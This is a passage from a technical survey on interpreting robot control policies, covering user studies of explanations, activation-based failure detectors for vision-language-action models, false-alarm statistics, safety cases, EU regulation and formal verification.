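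The robot drove for three seconds and stopped, and the participants then ranked five objects by their importance to the robot. The researchers used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare each ranking with the scores on which the outlines were based. Five objects form ten pairs, and without ties $\tau$ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by ten. The average $\tau$ was 0.52 with outlines and 0.42 without.

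This difference was statistically significant but small for a test in which the display contained the answer. People put about 7.1 of ten pairs in the right order without the outlines ($\tau$ = 0.42) and about 7.6 with them ($\tau$ = 0.52). They did fairly well without the outlines, perhaps because they ranked objects by their distance from the robot.

In the questionnaire, participants rated how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot's behaviour on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.6 with neither display, 5.5 with either one alone and 5.6 with both. The lidar rays increased the feeling of understanding as much as the outlines did, although they had no significant effect on the rankings. Neither display significantly changed the ratings of trust.

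De Heuvel and colleagues measured predictability only through these ratings. The robot stopped partway to its goal, so they could have tested predictability directly by asking participants where it would go next.

### Decision trees and critical states

Tambwekar and Gombolay asked 231 online participants to predict what a simulated self-driving car would do on a three-lane highway. Participants watched eight-second clips of the car and chose its next actions from five options. They answered four such questions without an explanation and then the same four with one. The explanation was a decision tree, text generated from the tree, a simplified version of that text, or a short computer program.

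One of their scores combines correctness with confidence:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{after}}\,\delta_i^{\text{after}} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{before}}\,\delta_i^{\text{before}},$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $c_i$ runs from 0.2 (not confident) to 1 (extremely confident). Someone who gives up a hesitant correct answer ($c = 0.4$) for a wrong one they are sure of loses 1.4 points. This is a sensible penalty, because a supervisor who is confidently wrong about a robot is more dangerous than one who is unsure.

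People answered over one more of the four questions correctly with the tree than with either text. Their combined score was also 2.5 points higher with the tree than with the simplified text. Yet they rated the simplified text as more useful. They seem to have judged the explanations mainly by how easy they were to take in. People with little experience of computer science did relatively better with the simplified text.

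Before answering the questions, some participants watched the car crash and others watched it reach the finish, with the same policy driving in both cases. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude to the system but predicted its actions, the study's measure of understanding, no less accurately.

All four explanations came from a tree that encoded the car's policy. If a tree only imitates a neural network, people who read it perfectly will still be wrong about the network wherever the two differ. The questions concerned ordinary driving, so the study doesn't show whether a tree helps people foresee a crash. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) comes closer to testing this. Participants directed a car through a simulated city, and some of the suggestions they received were wrong. They caught significantly more of these errors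 when the system balanced their preferences against their performance than when it gave them the kind of explanation they liked best.

Another approach is to show people a few well-chosen moments. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if the best action there is much better than the average one:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t,$$

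where $Q(s,a)$ is again the expected future reward after action $a$, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold. VIPER's weights are similar but use the worst action instead of the average. With the two actions from the VIPER example, the difference here is 52.5 in front of the wall and 0.5 on open floor.

Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a simulated car on a highway. The worse one crashed only about 9% more often, but it failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Sixty participants saw both policies, either in ten critical states each, in randomly chosen states, or in a one-minute recording. They then said how likely they would be to take control in particular situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. Trust ratings showed only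 a non-significant trend in the same direction.

To avoid showing ten nearly identical scenes, the researchers grouped the most critical states by their activations in the last hidden layer and picked one from each group. The participants saw only the road scenes. Using a hidden layer to choose scenes may be better than plotting it, but the study had no comparison group of participants who saw critical states chosen without the activations.

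A weakness of this method is that the policy's own value estimates determine which states count as critical. If a policy has never learned that pedestrians matter, states with a pedestrian won't be marked as critical, and viewers have to notice that they are missing. An earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, with 72 participants and the video game Pong, suggests that people find this hard. Trust ratings fell sharply when the displayed states included a wrong action, but they did not fall when an important state was missing, and people then took control only slightly more often. Almost half of the participants who had seen a policy act correctly took over unnecessarily in a critical state.

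Short videos can also help. Habibian and colleagues describe an experiment in which a policy had to build its behaviour from prototypes that people can recognise, such as turning right or going straight. Participants who watched a video of each prototype guessed the policy's next behaviour more accurately.

### A trial of activation plots

No published controlled trial appears to have given people activation plots of a robot and measured how well they predict its behaviour. The results for trees and critical states can't replace such a trial, because both show people situations and actions directly, while the reader of a plot has to work out what each region means.

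Such a trial could show everyone the same recordings, stopped two seconds before the robot either fails or succeeds. One group would see only the video, and another would also see the activation plot with the current moment marked. A further group should get a plot from an untrained network, since people may simply pay closer attention when they have something extra to study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of failures foreseen, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

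$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{0.1^2} \approx 385$$

answers about failures. With ten failures per person that is 39 people in each group, and probably more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

### Engineers, operators and bystanders

Engineers are the most plausible users of a plot because they have time to study it, can open the frame behind each point, and can test what they suspect. In the game Jumper, where the agent looks for carrots using a radar, Zhang and colleagues noticed that some states in the clusters for touching a carrot contained no carrot. They suspected that only the radar mattered, so they erased the carrot from another image, and the state stayed in its cluster. The agent might still act differently after this edit, so its action should be checked too. A study of engineers should count how many real faults they find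 in a fixed time with and without the plot, and whether their repairs work.

An operator supervising a running robot may have only seconds to decide whether to take over. Displays packed with information can improve an operator's awareness of the situation, but Habibian and colleagues warn that such displays also take more mental effort to process. Critical states suit operators better than a moving point on a map, because operators can study these states before the robot starts. Studies should test whether operators take control when the robot is about to fail and leave it alone otherwise.

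Bystanders usually have no training, no screen and no way to stop the robot. They need to know where it is about to move and whether it has detected them. Lights projected onto the floor could show its path, and Habibian and colleagues describe a hand-held device that uses touch to signal a mobile robot's planned direction. Researchers can test such signals by measuring whether people move out of the way in time.

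## Detecting robot failures from hidden activations

A failure detector is a program that checks a robot's activations at every time step and warns an operator who has only seconds to react and can't study a plot. It turns a hidden layer's activations into one number, a failure score, and gives the warning when the score crosses a threshold. The warnings are easy to check because each run ends in success or failure.

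### From activations to an alarm

Building a detector takes four steps.

1. Let the robot run, record its activations, and label each run as a success or a failure.
2. Fit a model that gives any new activations a failure score.
3. Set the alarm threshold, using successful runs that the model was not fitted to.
4. Test the detector on further runs, counting missed failures and false alarms and measuring how early the warnings come.

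The model in step 2 is usually a density model or a classifier. A density model learns what activations normally look like and gives unusual ones a high score. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) scores a VLA's last-layer activations by their Mahalanobis distance from those on the training data. This method requires no recorded failures, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. However, unusual states don't always lead to failure, and a robot can fail in a scene that looks normal.

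Seligmann and colleagues therefore added a second alarm, which goes off when the robot's successive plans keep contradicting each other. They tested both alarms on real robots and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On a block task with the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$, the distance alarm scored 0.73 and the plan comparison 0.95. On a drawer task with another VLA, the distance alarm scored 0.90 and the plan comparison 0.83. Combining the alarms gave 0.81 on the block task and 0.91 on the drawer task, so the combination was more dependable across tasks but not always better than the best single alarm.

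A classifier learns from failures as well as successes. The simplest is a linear probe trained to give the probability of failure.

For step 3, many researchers use conformal prediction. In the basic version, they take the highest score from each of $n$ successful runs and set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest of these scores, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. With 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, if it comes from the same conditions as the other 99.

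Step 4 often produces an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it covers all possible thresholds, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a particular threshold will cause.

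### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a robot fails in 1% of its runs, and a detector catches 90% of the failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of the successes. In 10,000 runs, it catches 90 of the 100 failures and raises 495 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%.$$

If half of the runs failed, as in many laboratory tests, the same detector would raise 4,500 real alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be real. An operator who expected the same percentage on a working robot would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

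If 1% of runs fail, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be real. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.9% takes about 330 successful runs, even if none of them triggers a false alarm.

Scoring each time step separately makes the problem worse, because a false alarm can occur at any of the hundreds of steps in a run. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut OpenVLA's success on five simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe on one layer to recognise the last 15 or 20 steps before a failure. Within failed runs, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972. The area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.352, because few steps come just before a failure.

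They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with normal images, but the probe still averaged 3.32 separate warnings per run under those conditions. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 such runs, but an operator would still have to respond to about three warnings per run.

The AUROC of 0.972 is probably too high as well. Mahato and Ren tested the probe on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the runs used to fit it. They describe the result as separability after the fact, not prediction. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. A fair test needs at least new starting positions, and preferably new tasks.

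### Simulated humanoids facing unusual opponents

In an early analysis of this kind, *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied simulated humanoid robots that play two-player games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. Some opponents behaved very strangely. In a game where the robot has to get past a blocker, one blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

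The robot's network has two hidden layers of 64 units, so Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations at each of 20,000 time steps per opponent. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the activations from games against one normal opponent. This density model adds up 20 bell-shaped clouds, each with its own weight $w_k$, centre $\mu_k$ and covariance matrix $C_k$:

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, C_k).$$

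They compared models with 5 to 80 clouds, using a standard statistical criterion and the likelihood of held-out data. Models with 20 clouds did best in most cases.

The strange opponents produced the least likely activations, and those produced by an opponent that moved at random were only slightly more likely. In most of the games, other normal opponents produced activations about as likely as the held-out data. But in humanoid sumo, the activations they produced were as unlikely as those from the random opponent. An alarm based on this model would therefore have gone off whenever the sumo robot met a new but ordinary opponent.

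A more general weakness is that the density model detected unfamiliar situations, most of which caused the robot no trouble. The random opponent produced activations almost as unusual as the strange opponents did, but it won less than 1% of the sumo and blocking games.

Gleave and colleagues also drew a t-SNE plot for one of the penalty-kick robots, using 5,000 time steps per opponent. The points for the strange, random and normal opponents formed separate groups, and those for the strange opponent were the most spread out. Gleave and colleagues had tried eight perplexities between 5 and 1,000 and chosen 250 because its plot looked clearest. The clear separation is therefore much weaker evidence than the likelihoods, and t-SNE doesn't reliably show how spread out a group is. The study shows that the activations were unusual, but it doesn't show that a working detector was possible, because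 they didn't set an alarm threshold or count false alarms.

### Detecting failures on unfamiliar tasks

VLAs are meant to handle tasks that nobody has recorded in advance, so a detector for them should work on new tasks too. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, tested this by leaving some tasks out when they trained their detector. It takes the activations $h_\tau$ of a VLA's last layer, passes them through a small network $g$, and adds up the results over the run:

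$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(h_\tau)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the score up in failed runs and down in successful ones. It only requires knowing whether each run failed, not when.

In simulation, failed runs last until a time limit, whereas successful LIBERO runs stop as soon as the robot finishes. A detector that only counted time steps would therefore look perfect. Gu and colleagues avoided this by comparing LIBERO runs of the same task at the time step when the shortest run ended.

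They tested three VLAs in simulation and one on a real Franka Panda arm. The arm attempted 13 tasks, including closing a drawer, placing a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. They kept three of the tasks for testing. The table gives AUROCs for the detector and for a simpler method, which checks whether the activations are closer to those of past successes or past failures.

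| VLA and test | Detector, seen tasks | Detector, unseen tasks | Nearest neighbours, seen | Nearest neighbours, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| $\pi_0$ reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

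The detector clearly beats chance on unseen simulated tasks, but its advantage over nearest neighbours is less certain. When Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment with different tasks left out, the detector's scores on those tasks had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.12, depending on the test. Its score of 0.64 on the real arm means that it would rank a failed run below a successful one more than a third of the time.

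Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee on unseen tasks, because the new runs don't come from the same conditions as the runs used to set the threshold. On three of the five tests, the detector gave more false alarms than the chosen limit allowed.

Gu and colleagues judged the warning times by having people watch the failed runs and mark when they would have taken over. The detector often gave its warning before the times they marked. With $\pi_0$-FAST on LIBERO, it had already predicted 40% of the failures after the first time step. Nothing has gone wrong at that point, so the detector was probably responding to a difficult task or starting position. Such early warnings could help someone decide whether to let the robot start, but they aren't evidence that the system detects mistakes as they happen.

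### Warnings that come in time

A warning before the end of a run may still come too late to prevent the failure. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) therefore estimated a point of no return for each failed run. They restored the simulator to saved moments around the alarms and let OpenVLA continue from each one four times, with some randomness in its actions. The point of no return is the earliest tested moment where every continuation failed, both from that moment and from all later tested ones.

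The researchers recorded 500 runs on the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, about half of them successful, and held out 95 for testing. At each time step, a linear classifier predicted whether the run would succeed from the average activations over the previous 40 steps. A second version used 2,048 features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the activations. Over all held-out moments, the AUROC was 0.80 with the activations and 0.81 with the features. Before the point of no return, it was 0.65 with the activations and 0.71 with the features, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

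| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

None of these thresholds would suit a robot that rarely fails. At a 1% failure rate, even the strictest threshold would give about 3 timely warnings and 139 false alarms in 1,000 runs.

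The point of no return is a rough estimate, because four attempts will often all fail even when a quarter of all continuations from that moment would succeed. Attempts that start near the end of a run may also fail because the robot runs out of time. When Rogers and colleagues calculated the AUROCs before the point of no return, they therefore excluded failures where that point came after step 420 of 520. The held-out runs came from the same ten tasks as the training runs, so the scores don't measure how well failures can be detected on unseen tasks.

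The activations came from the first layer of the language model and were averaged over the positions that hold the camera image. This layer is so close to the input that the classifier may be relying on the contents of the scene rather than on anything OpenVLA has computed about it. A classifier that receives only the images would be a useful comparison.

The features were meant to show what goes wrong as well as when. Feature 480 was the most convincing example. Of the 30 runs in which it was strongest, 29 failed, and they came from four tasks. It was usually strong when the robot had almost stopped moving near the object it was supposed to move. An engineer could use this feature to search for stalled grasps in a large collection of recordings.

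Three other features had equally high failure rates, but the runs that activated them most strongly all came from one task, putting two moka pots on a stove. OpenVLA failed at that task 88% of the time, so a feature that only detected the task would appear to predict failure almost as well.

Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the features, then tested whether another model could use the descriptions to tell which video clips activated each feature. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they swapped the descriptions between features. One description did worse than chance. They conclude that the features indicate success or failure but don't necessarily cause it.

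### Alarms that come with an explanation

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used the same features to detect failures and to explain them. They gave a feature a name, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", only if the named fact was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active. The name then had to pass the same test on new runs.

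The detector tracks whether each named feature is on, how much of the time it has recently been on, and how often it switches. These numbers form a list $z_t$, and the basic version of the failure score is a weighted sum of them. The difference from the average score in successful runs, $\bar s$, therefore divides exactly into one part per number:

$$s_t - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar{z}_j).$$

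Adding up the parts for each name shows which names contributed most to the alarm. A language model then turns the record into a short note. According to the note for one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the policy had decided five times to close the gripper, but the record showed no sign that it ever detected a grasp.

The next table compares this detector with one that uses the full activations. The numbers in brackets are the shares of successful runs with a false alarm.

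| VLA and test | Full activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real arm, pot and lid | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
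| $\pi_{0.5}$, real arm, stacking cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

Using the named features instead of the full activations makes the failure detector readable with little loss of accuracy. The OpenVLA test runs mix new starting positions with one unseen task per group of ten, so these scores don't separately measure how well the detector handles an unfamiliar task.

The real-arm results are much less certain. They come from 19 attempts with the pot and 22 with the cups, and their confidence intervals include chance. The detector raised no false alarms with the cups, but only eight of those attempts were successful, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31%. Other versions of the detector reached 0.84 and 0.70, but these scores are optimistic because they were the best of several on the same attempts. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results to short recordings, since the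 operator stopped the arm about two seconds after an attempt went wrong.

Most alarms come after the failure has begun. With $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, the named features detected 99% of the failures, but the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure started. That may be soon enough to stop a robot before it drops a pot, but not to prevent a failure that does immediate harm, such as hitting someone.

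The notes describe the record well but often give the wrong type of failure. For OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and movement matched the record. The language model named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, while a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. On the real arm, the language model correctly identified 3 of the 8 pot-and-lid failures that could be checked. It often confused failing to grasp the lid with failing to place it, because the features for holding a lid sometimes activated briefly when the hand was empty.

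The notes on the policy's decisions also call for caution. When Ahmed and colleagues forced a feature named for forward movement to stay on, $\pi_{0.5}$ moved the arm the opposite way. The feature's name reliably predicted what the robot was about to do but did not reliably describe how the feature affected the action.

### What a plot adds to a detector

Gleave and colleagues' density model used all 128 activations, and the VLA detectors use a whole layer's activations or features extracted from them. None of these detectors works from a two-dimensional plot, though Gu and colleagues also drew t-SNE plots and present the first as the inspiration for their detector.

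That plot shows $\pi_0$-FAST on the LIBERO-10 tasks. Points from failed runs on different tasks gather in one region, which Gu and colleagues call the "failure zone". In one run, the path enters this region after the robot drops a pot. The plot suggested that a single detector could work for many tasks, and the tests on unseen tasks later supported this.

The plot has other possible explanations. When $\pi_0$-FAST failed, the arm usually moved into strange positions and out of the camera's view, so the images from different tasks may have become more alike. The colours also partly reflect time, because points from failed runs change from blue to red as the run goes on, while points from successful runs stay blue. A region of points from late in a run would therefore look much like a region of failure.

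The plots for the other robots look different. OpenVLA often froze or shook in place when it failed, and its failures form small clusters all over the plot. On the real Franka arm, successes and failures are mixed together. Yet on seen tasks the detector did better on the real arm (0.87) than with OpenVLA (0.73), so the activations held information about failures that the plot didn't show. On unseen tasks the detector did worse on the real arm than with OpenVLA. Gu and colleagues think the variety of failures on the real arm explains both the mixed plot and the low score.

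A fair test of the plot would train the same kind of detector on only the two plotted numbers and compare its AUROC with the full detector's. PCA would suit this test better than t-SNE, which can't place new moments on an existing plot. The closest result is from another method Gu and colleagues tried, which uses PCA to reduce the activations to between 32 and 128 dimensions and then clusters them. On the real arm it scored 0.52 on seen tasks and 0.50 on unseen ones, about chance. The clustering may partly explain the low scores, but they give little reason to expect two dimensions to do better.

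A single point also doesn't show what happened before it. When Ahmed and colleagues removed recent history from their detector, its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on LIBERO-Object and from 0.92 to 0.79 on LIBERO-Goal. A plot can show history as a path, but someone has to judge the path's shape while the robot is moving.

Plots may be more useful to engineers after testing, for checking whether missed failures or false alarms lie close together and share a cause.

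## What safety approval requires and what plots can supply

A plot may help an engineer find and repair a fault, but someone still has to decide whether to allow the repaired robot to work near people. That decision is often based on a safety case, a written argument, with evidence for each step, that the risk is acceptable under stated operating conditions.

A safety case for the wheeled robot with three sensors might claim that it will injure someone less than once in a million hours in a warehouse with dry floors and wide aisles. The argument could be that the policy seldom drives the robot at a person, and that a separate scanner stops the robot when it does. Test runs would support the first claim, and measured stopping distances would support the second. The robot needs more room to stop on a wet floor, so this evidence would not justify using it there.

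AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, guides engineers through building a safety argument for a learned component. Its six stages are defining the component's role in safety, setting its requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. AMLAS was written for supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. A 2025 version called AMLAS-RL adapts it to reinforcement learning, where the robot learns by trial and error. The requirements in AMLAS centre on performance and robustness, which a team can test without knowing what any hidden layer represents.

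### What the standards and laws require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the robot as installed for a particular job. The main changes in part 1 include a force test, two classes of robot and cybersecurity requirements. Part 1 has headings on speed limits, stopping distances and separation from people, but none mentions machine learning or explainability. The series applies only to workplaces that exclude the public, so it wouldn't cover a home robot.

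*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, contains the most direct demand for an explanation. It applies from 20 January 2027. Where relevant, an autonomous machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must tell operators "what it is going to do and why" in a form they can understand. It must also stay within its defined task and space, and record data on the decisions of its safety software. The data must remain available for a year, but only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance if an authority asks.

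The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term might cover only machines that keep learning in use, or also those that finished learning before sale (Cristal Standards, 2025). Most robot policies have fixed weights, so under the narrow reading their makers would not have to give operators this explanation.

An outside body must assess self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform a safety function, such as detecting people. The requirement doesn't cover the rest of the machine, so manufacturers have a reason to leave safety to a separate, simpler device.

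The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has broader transparency requirements for high-risk systems. Organisations that use such a system and the people who oversee it must be able to interpret its output. The act also sets requirements for accuracy and robustness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

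The Omnibus also means that the AI Act's technical requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery, including robots. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, this spares manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act. How much explanation manufacturers will have to provide depends on how the Commission words the new requirements.

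A recital in the Omnibus also states that software intended only for automation or convenience has no safety function. A control policy meant only to move boxes might therefore not count as a safety component, even though its mistakes could injure people.

Aviation guidance gives explainability a larger role. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, treats explainability for developers and for post-flight analysis as part of the evidence that the system is safe, and explainability during operation as part of human factors. In a 2026 paper, EASA lists users, organisations and authorities as those who need explanations. It also calls for evidence that the system works safely within its declared operating conditions, including robustness tests and checks on the training data.

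EASA proposed detailed specifications in 2025, in response to the AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, so they would not yet apply to a drone policy trained by trial and error. None of these standards, laws and methods requires a plot of the hidden layers for approval.

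### Finding hazards and choosing tests

Plots can still help manufacturers identify hazards, which is part of the work that approval depends on. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe injuries would be, and reduce the risk. It cannot estimate or reduce the risk from a hazard it has not identified, so a method that occasionally reveals one is worth having even if it is often wrong.

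The best case for activation plots is that they can prompt useful checks even if they aren't accurate everywhere. Researchers who mapped the agent that played Ninja suspected from the map that it was responding to a wall instead of a mushroom. The plot of the object-picking robot showed that one agent's hidden layer did not respond to the camera. Checking a false lead takes a few test runs, while a real one can expose a fault that the team would have missed. But a plot with nothing odd on it is not evidence that the robot is safe, because the projection may have hidden the problem.

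Plots can also help engineers decide what to test. Suppose they find that a small cluster on the plot contains moments when someone was crouching near the robot, which happens in 1% of runs. Ordinary testing would take about 30,000 runs to include 300 with a crouching person. The engineers could instead stage 300 such runs and learn about as much about this hazard.

Engineers should define the test by the crouching person rather than by the cluster, because the cluster may be an artifact of t-SNE, and retraining the policy may move it or break it up. Retraining also changes the policy itself, so engineers should repeat the earlier tests as well as redraw the plot.

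### Investigating an incident

After an accident, investigators need to reconstruct what the robot sensed and did. *When neuro-robots go wrong* (Khan and Olds, 2023) compares the record needed for this to an aircraft's flight data recorder. The paper attributes the requirement to an EU "Convention on Roboethics 2025", which is not a law. The binding rule for machinery is narrower and requires a record of the safety software's decisions.

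In one of their examples, robots at a Japanese hotel mistook guests' snoring for requests and woke them up. An ordinary log would record what the robot heard and that it responded. If the speech system was a neural network, a plot of its activations could also show whether the points for snoring overlapped with those for spoken requests. Overlap would suggest that the network had failed to separate the two sounds, while separation would suggest a fault in a later stage. Investigators would then need to test either explanation by altering the sound or the activations.

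The log should store more than the plotted positions, because nobody can recover the full activations from two numbers. If the policy has no memory and its weights are fixed, the log can store the sensor readings instead of the activations, since investigators can feed the readings through the same version of the network and recompute every layer. For a robot like the simulated ANYmal, with 36 readings fifty times a second and four bytes per reading, storing the readings takes about 0.6 gigabytes a day. For a recurrent policy, the log must also include the policy's memory at the start of the recording.

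To use this method, investigators must know exactly which version of the network was running. The Machinery Regulation already requires a log of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, kept for five years after each upload. A manufacturer could keep the same kind of log for the network.

### How much failure-free runs prove

A safety case usually needs an upper limit on how often the robot does something dangerous. Suppose it fails with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

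$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%. If one of the $n$ runs fails, the upper limit on that rate rises to about $4.7/n$.

To support a claim that a policy causes less than one serious injury per million hours, developers would need about three million one-hour runs without a serious injury. One robot would take 342 years to complete them, and a hundred robots almost three and a half years. The policy would have to stay unchanged throughout.

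The team must also decide beforehand what counts as a failure, because it could make almost any robot look safe by deciding afterwards which failures were dangerous. Khan and Olds report that robots in the field usually go only a few hours between failures of any kind, though most of these presumably hurt nobody.

A plot of the same runs cannot lower the limit. Two policies could have identical activations and actions on dry floors, yet only the second crashes on wet floors, where it always does. If the floor is wet in 1% of runs, there is a 4.9% chance that 300 runs include no wet floor. In that case the two policies produce the same recordings and therefore the same plots under any projection, so no one could tell from the plots which policy will crash.

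Activations can contain more information than a list of successes and failures. For example, they might show how close the robot came to a collision in each run. An engineer could fit a curve to these near misses and estimate how often a collision would occur. This estimate can give a limit below $3/n$, but only by assuming that collisions follow the same pattern as near misses. That assumption needs its own evidence, and it fails for the wet floor, where crashes are unrelated to near misses on dry floors.

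The $3/n$ limit also applies only if the test runs resemble the conditions of use. Three million runs in one warehouse don't establish the failure rate in another warehouse with shinier floors.

### Untested conditions and live operation

Engineers could make a few recordings in untested conditions, such as a new warehouse, and see whether the points fall in familiar regions of the plot. Points far from the old ones would be a good reason to run more tests, although they can also appear when the robot is working well. Points in familiar regions would be weak reassurance, since unfamiliar inputs can land inside familiar clusters, as Liu and colleagues' texture pictures did.

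The coloured plane of a built-in two-dimensional layer includes points that no test has reached, but engineers don't know which point a new situation will produce.

The obstacle for an operator watching the plot is reaction time. If the operator takes two seconds to notice a change, interpret it and press the stop button, a robot moving at one metre per second travels two metres before it begins to brake. With an automatic device that reacts in a tenth of a second, it would travel ten centimetres. Failure detectors that use the full activations can react faster than a person, but those tested so far miss failures and raise false alarms.

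Under the Machinery Regulation, designers should also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", and watching a point move around a plot all day fits that description. The regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, so a manufacturer can't substitute an attentive operator for those safeguards.

### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification proves that a network obeys a rule for every input in a stated range. Interval analysis did this for the wheeled robot. Wurm proved that checking such rules is hard in general, but it is often feasible for small networks. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to prove some safety properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs.

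A proof about a network is not yet a proof about a robot. On paper, the wheeled robot never touches the wall, because its speed equals its measured distance from it. Now suppose that the front sensor overestimates the distance by three centimetres. The true distance $d$ then follows

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{\mathrm{d}t} = -(d + 0.03), \qquad d(t) = 0.53\,e^{-t} - 0.03$$

for a robot that starts half a metre away. It hits the wall after 2.9 seconds, at three centimetres per second. The network is the same and the proof about its formula is still correct, but the assumption about the sensor was wrong. Engineers can include sensor errors in a proof, but only those they think of and can put a limit on.

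Safety rules are harder to check for camera-based policies. Engineers can easily state a rule about a distance reading, but nobody has an exact formula for the set of images that contain a person, so engineers can't write "always stop for a person" in a form that a solver can check. They can prove that small changes to particular images don't change the action, but the proof doesn't cover other images. A vision-language-action model is also far larger than the networks that Reluplex checked.

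### Limits that work without the network

An independent safety limit is a separate device that slows or stops the robot whatever the policy commands. ISO's standard includes speed and separation monitoring, which keeps the robot a safe distance from people, and power and force limiting, which restricts how hard it can press or strike.

To see how the first can work, suppose that a person walks towards the robot at speed $v_p$ while the robot moves towards the person at speed $v_r$. The device takes a time $t_r$ to react, and the robot then brakes evenly to a halt in a time $t_b$. With a margin $m$ for measurement error, the device has to trigger at a distance of at least

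$$S = v_p\,(t_r + t_b) + v_r\,t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_r\,t_b + m.$$

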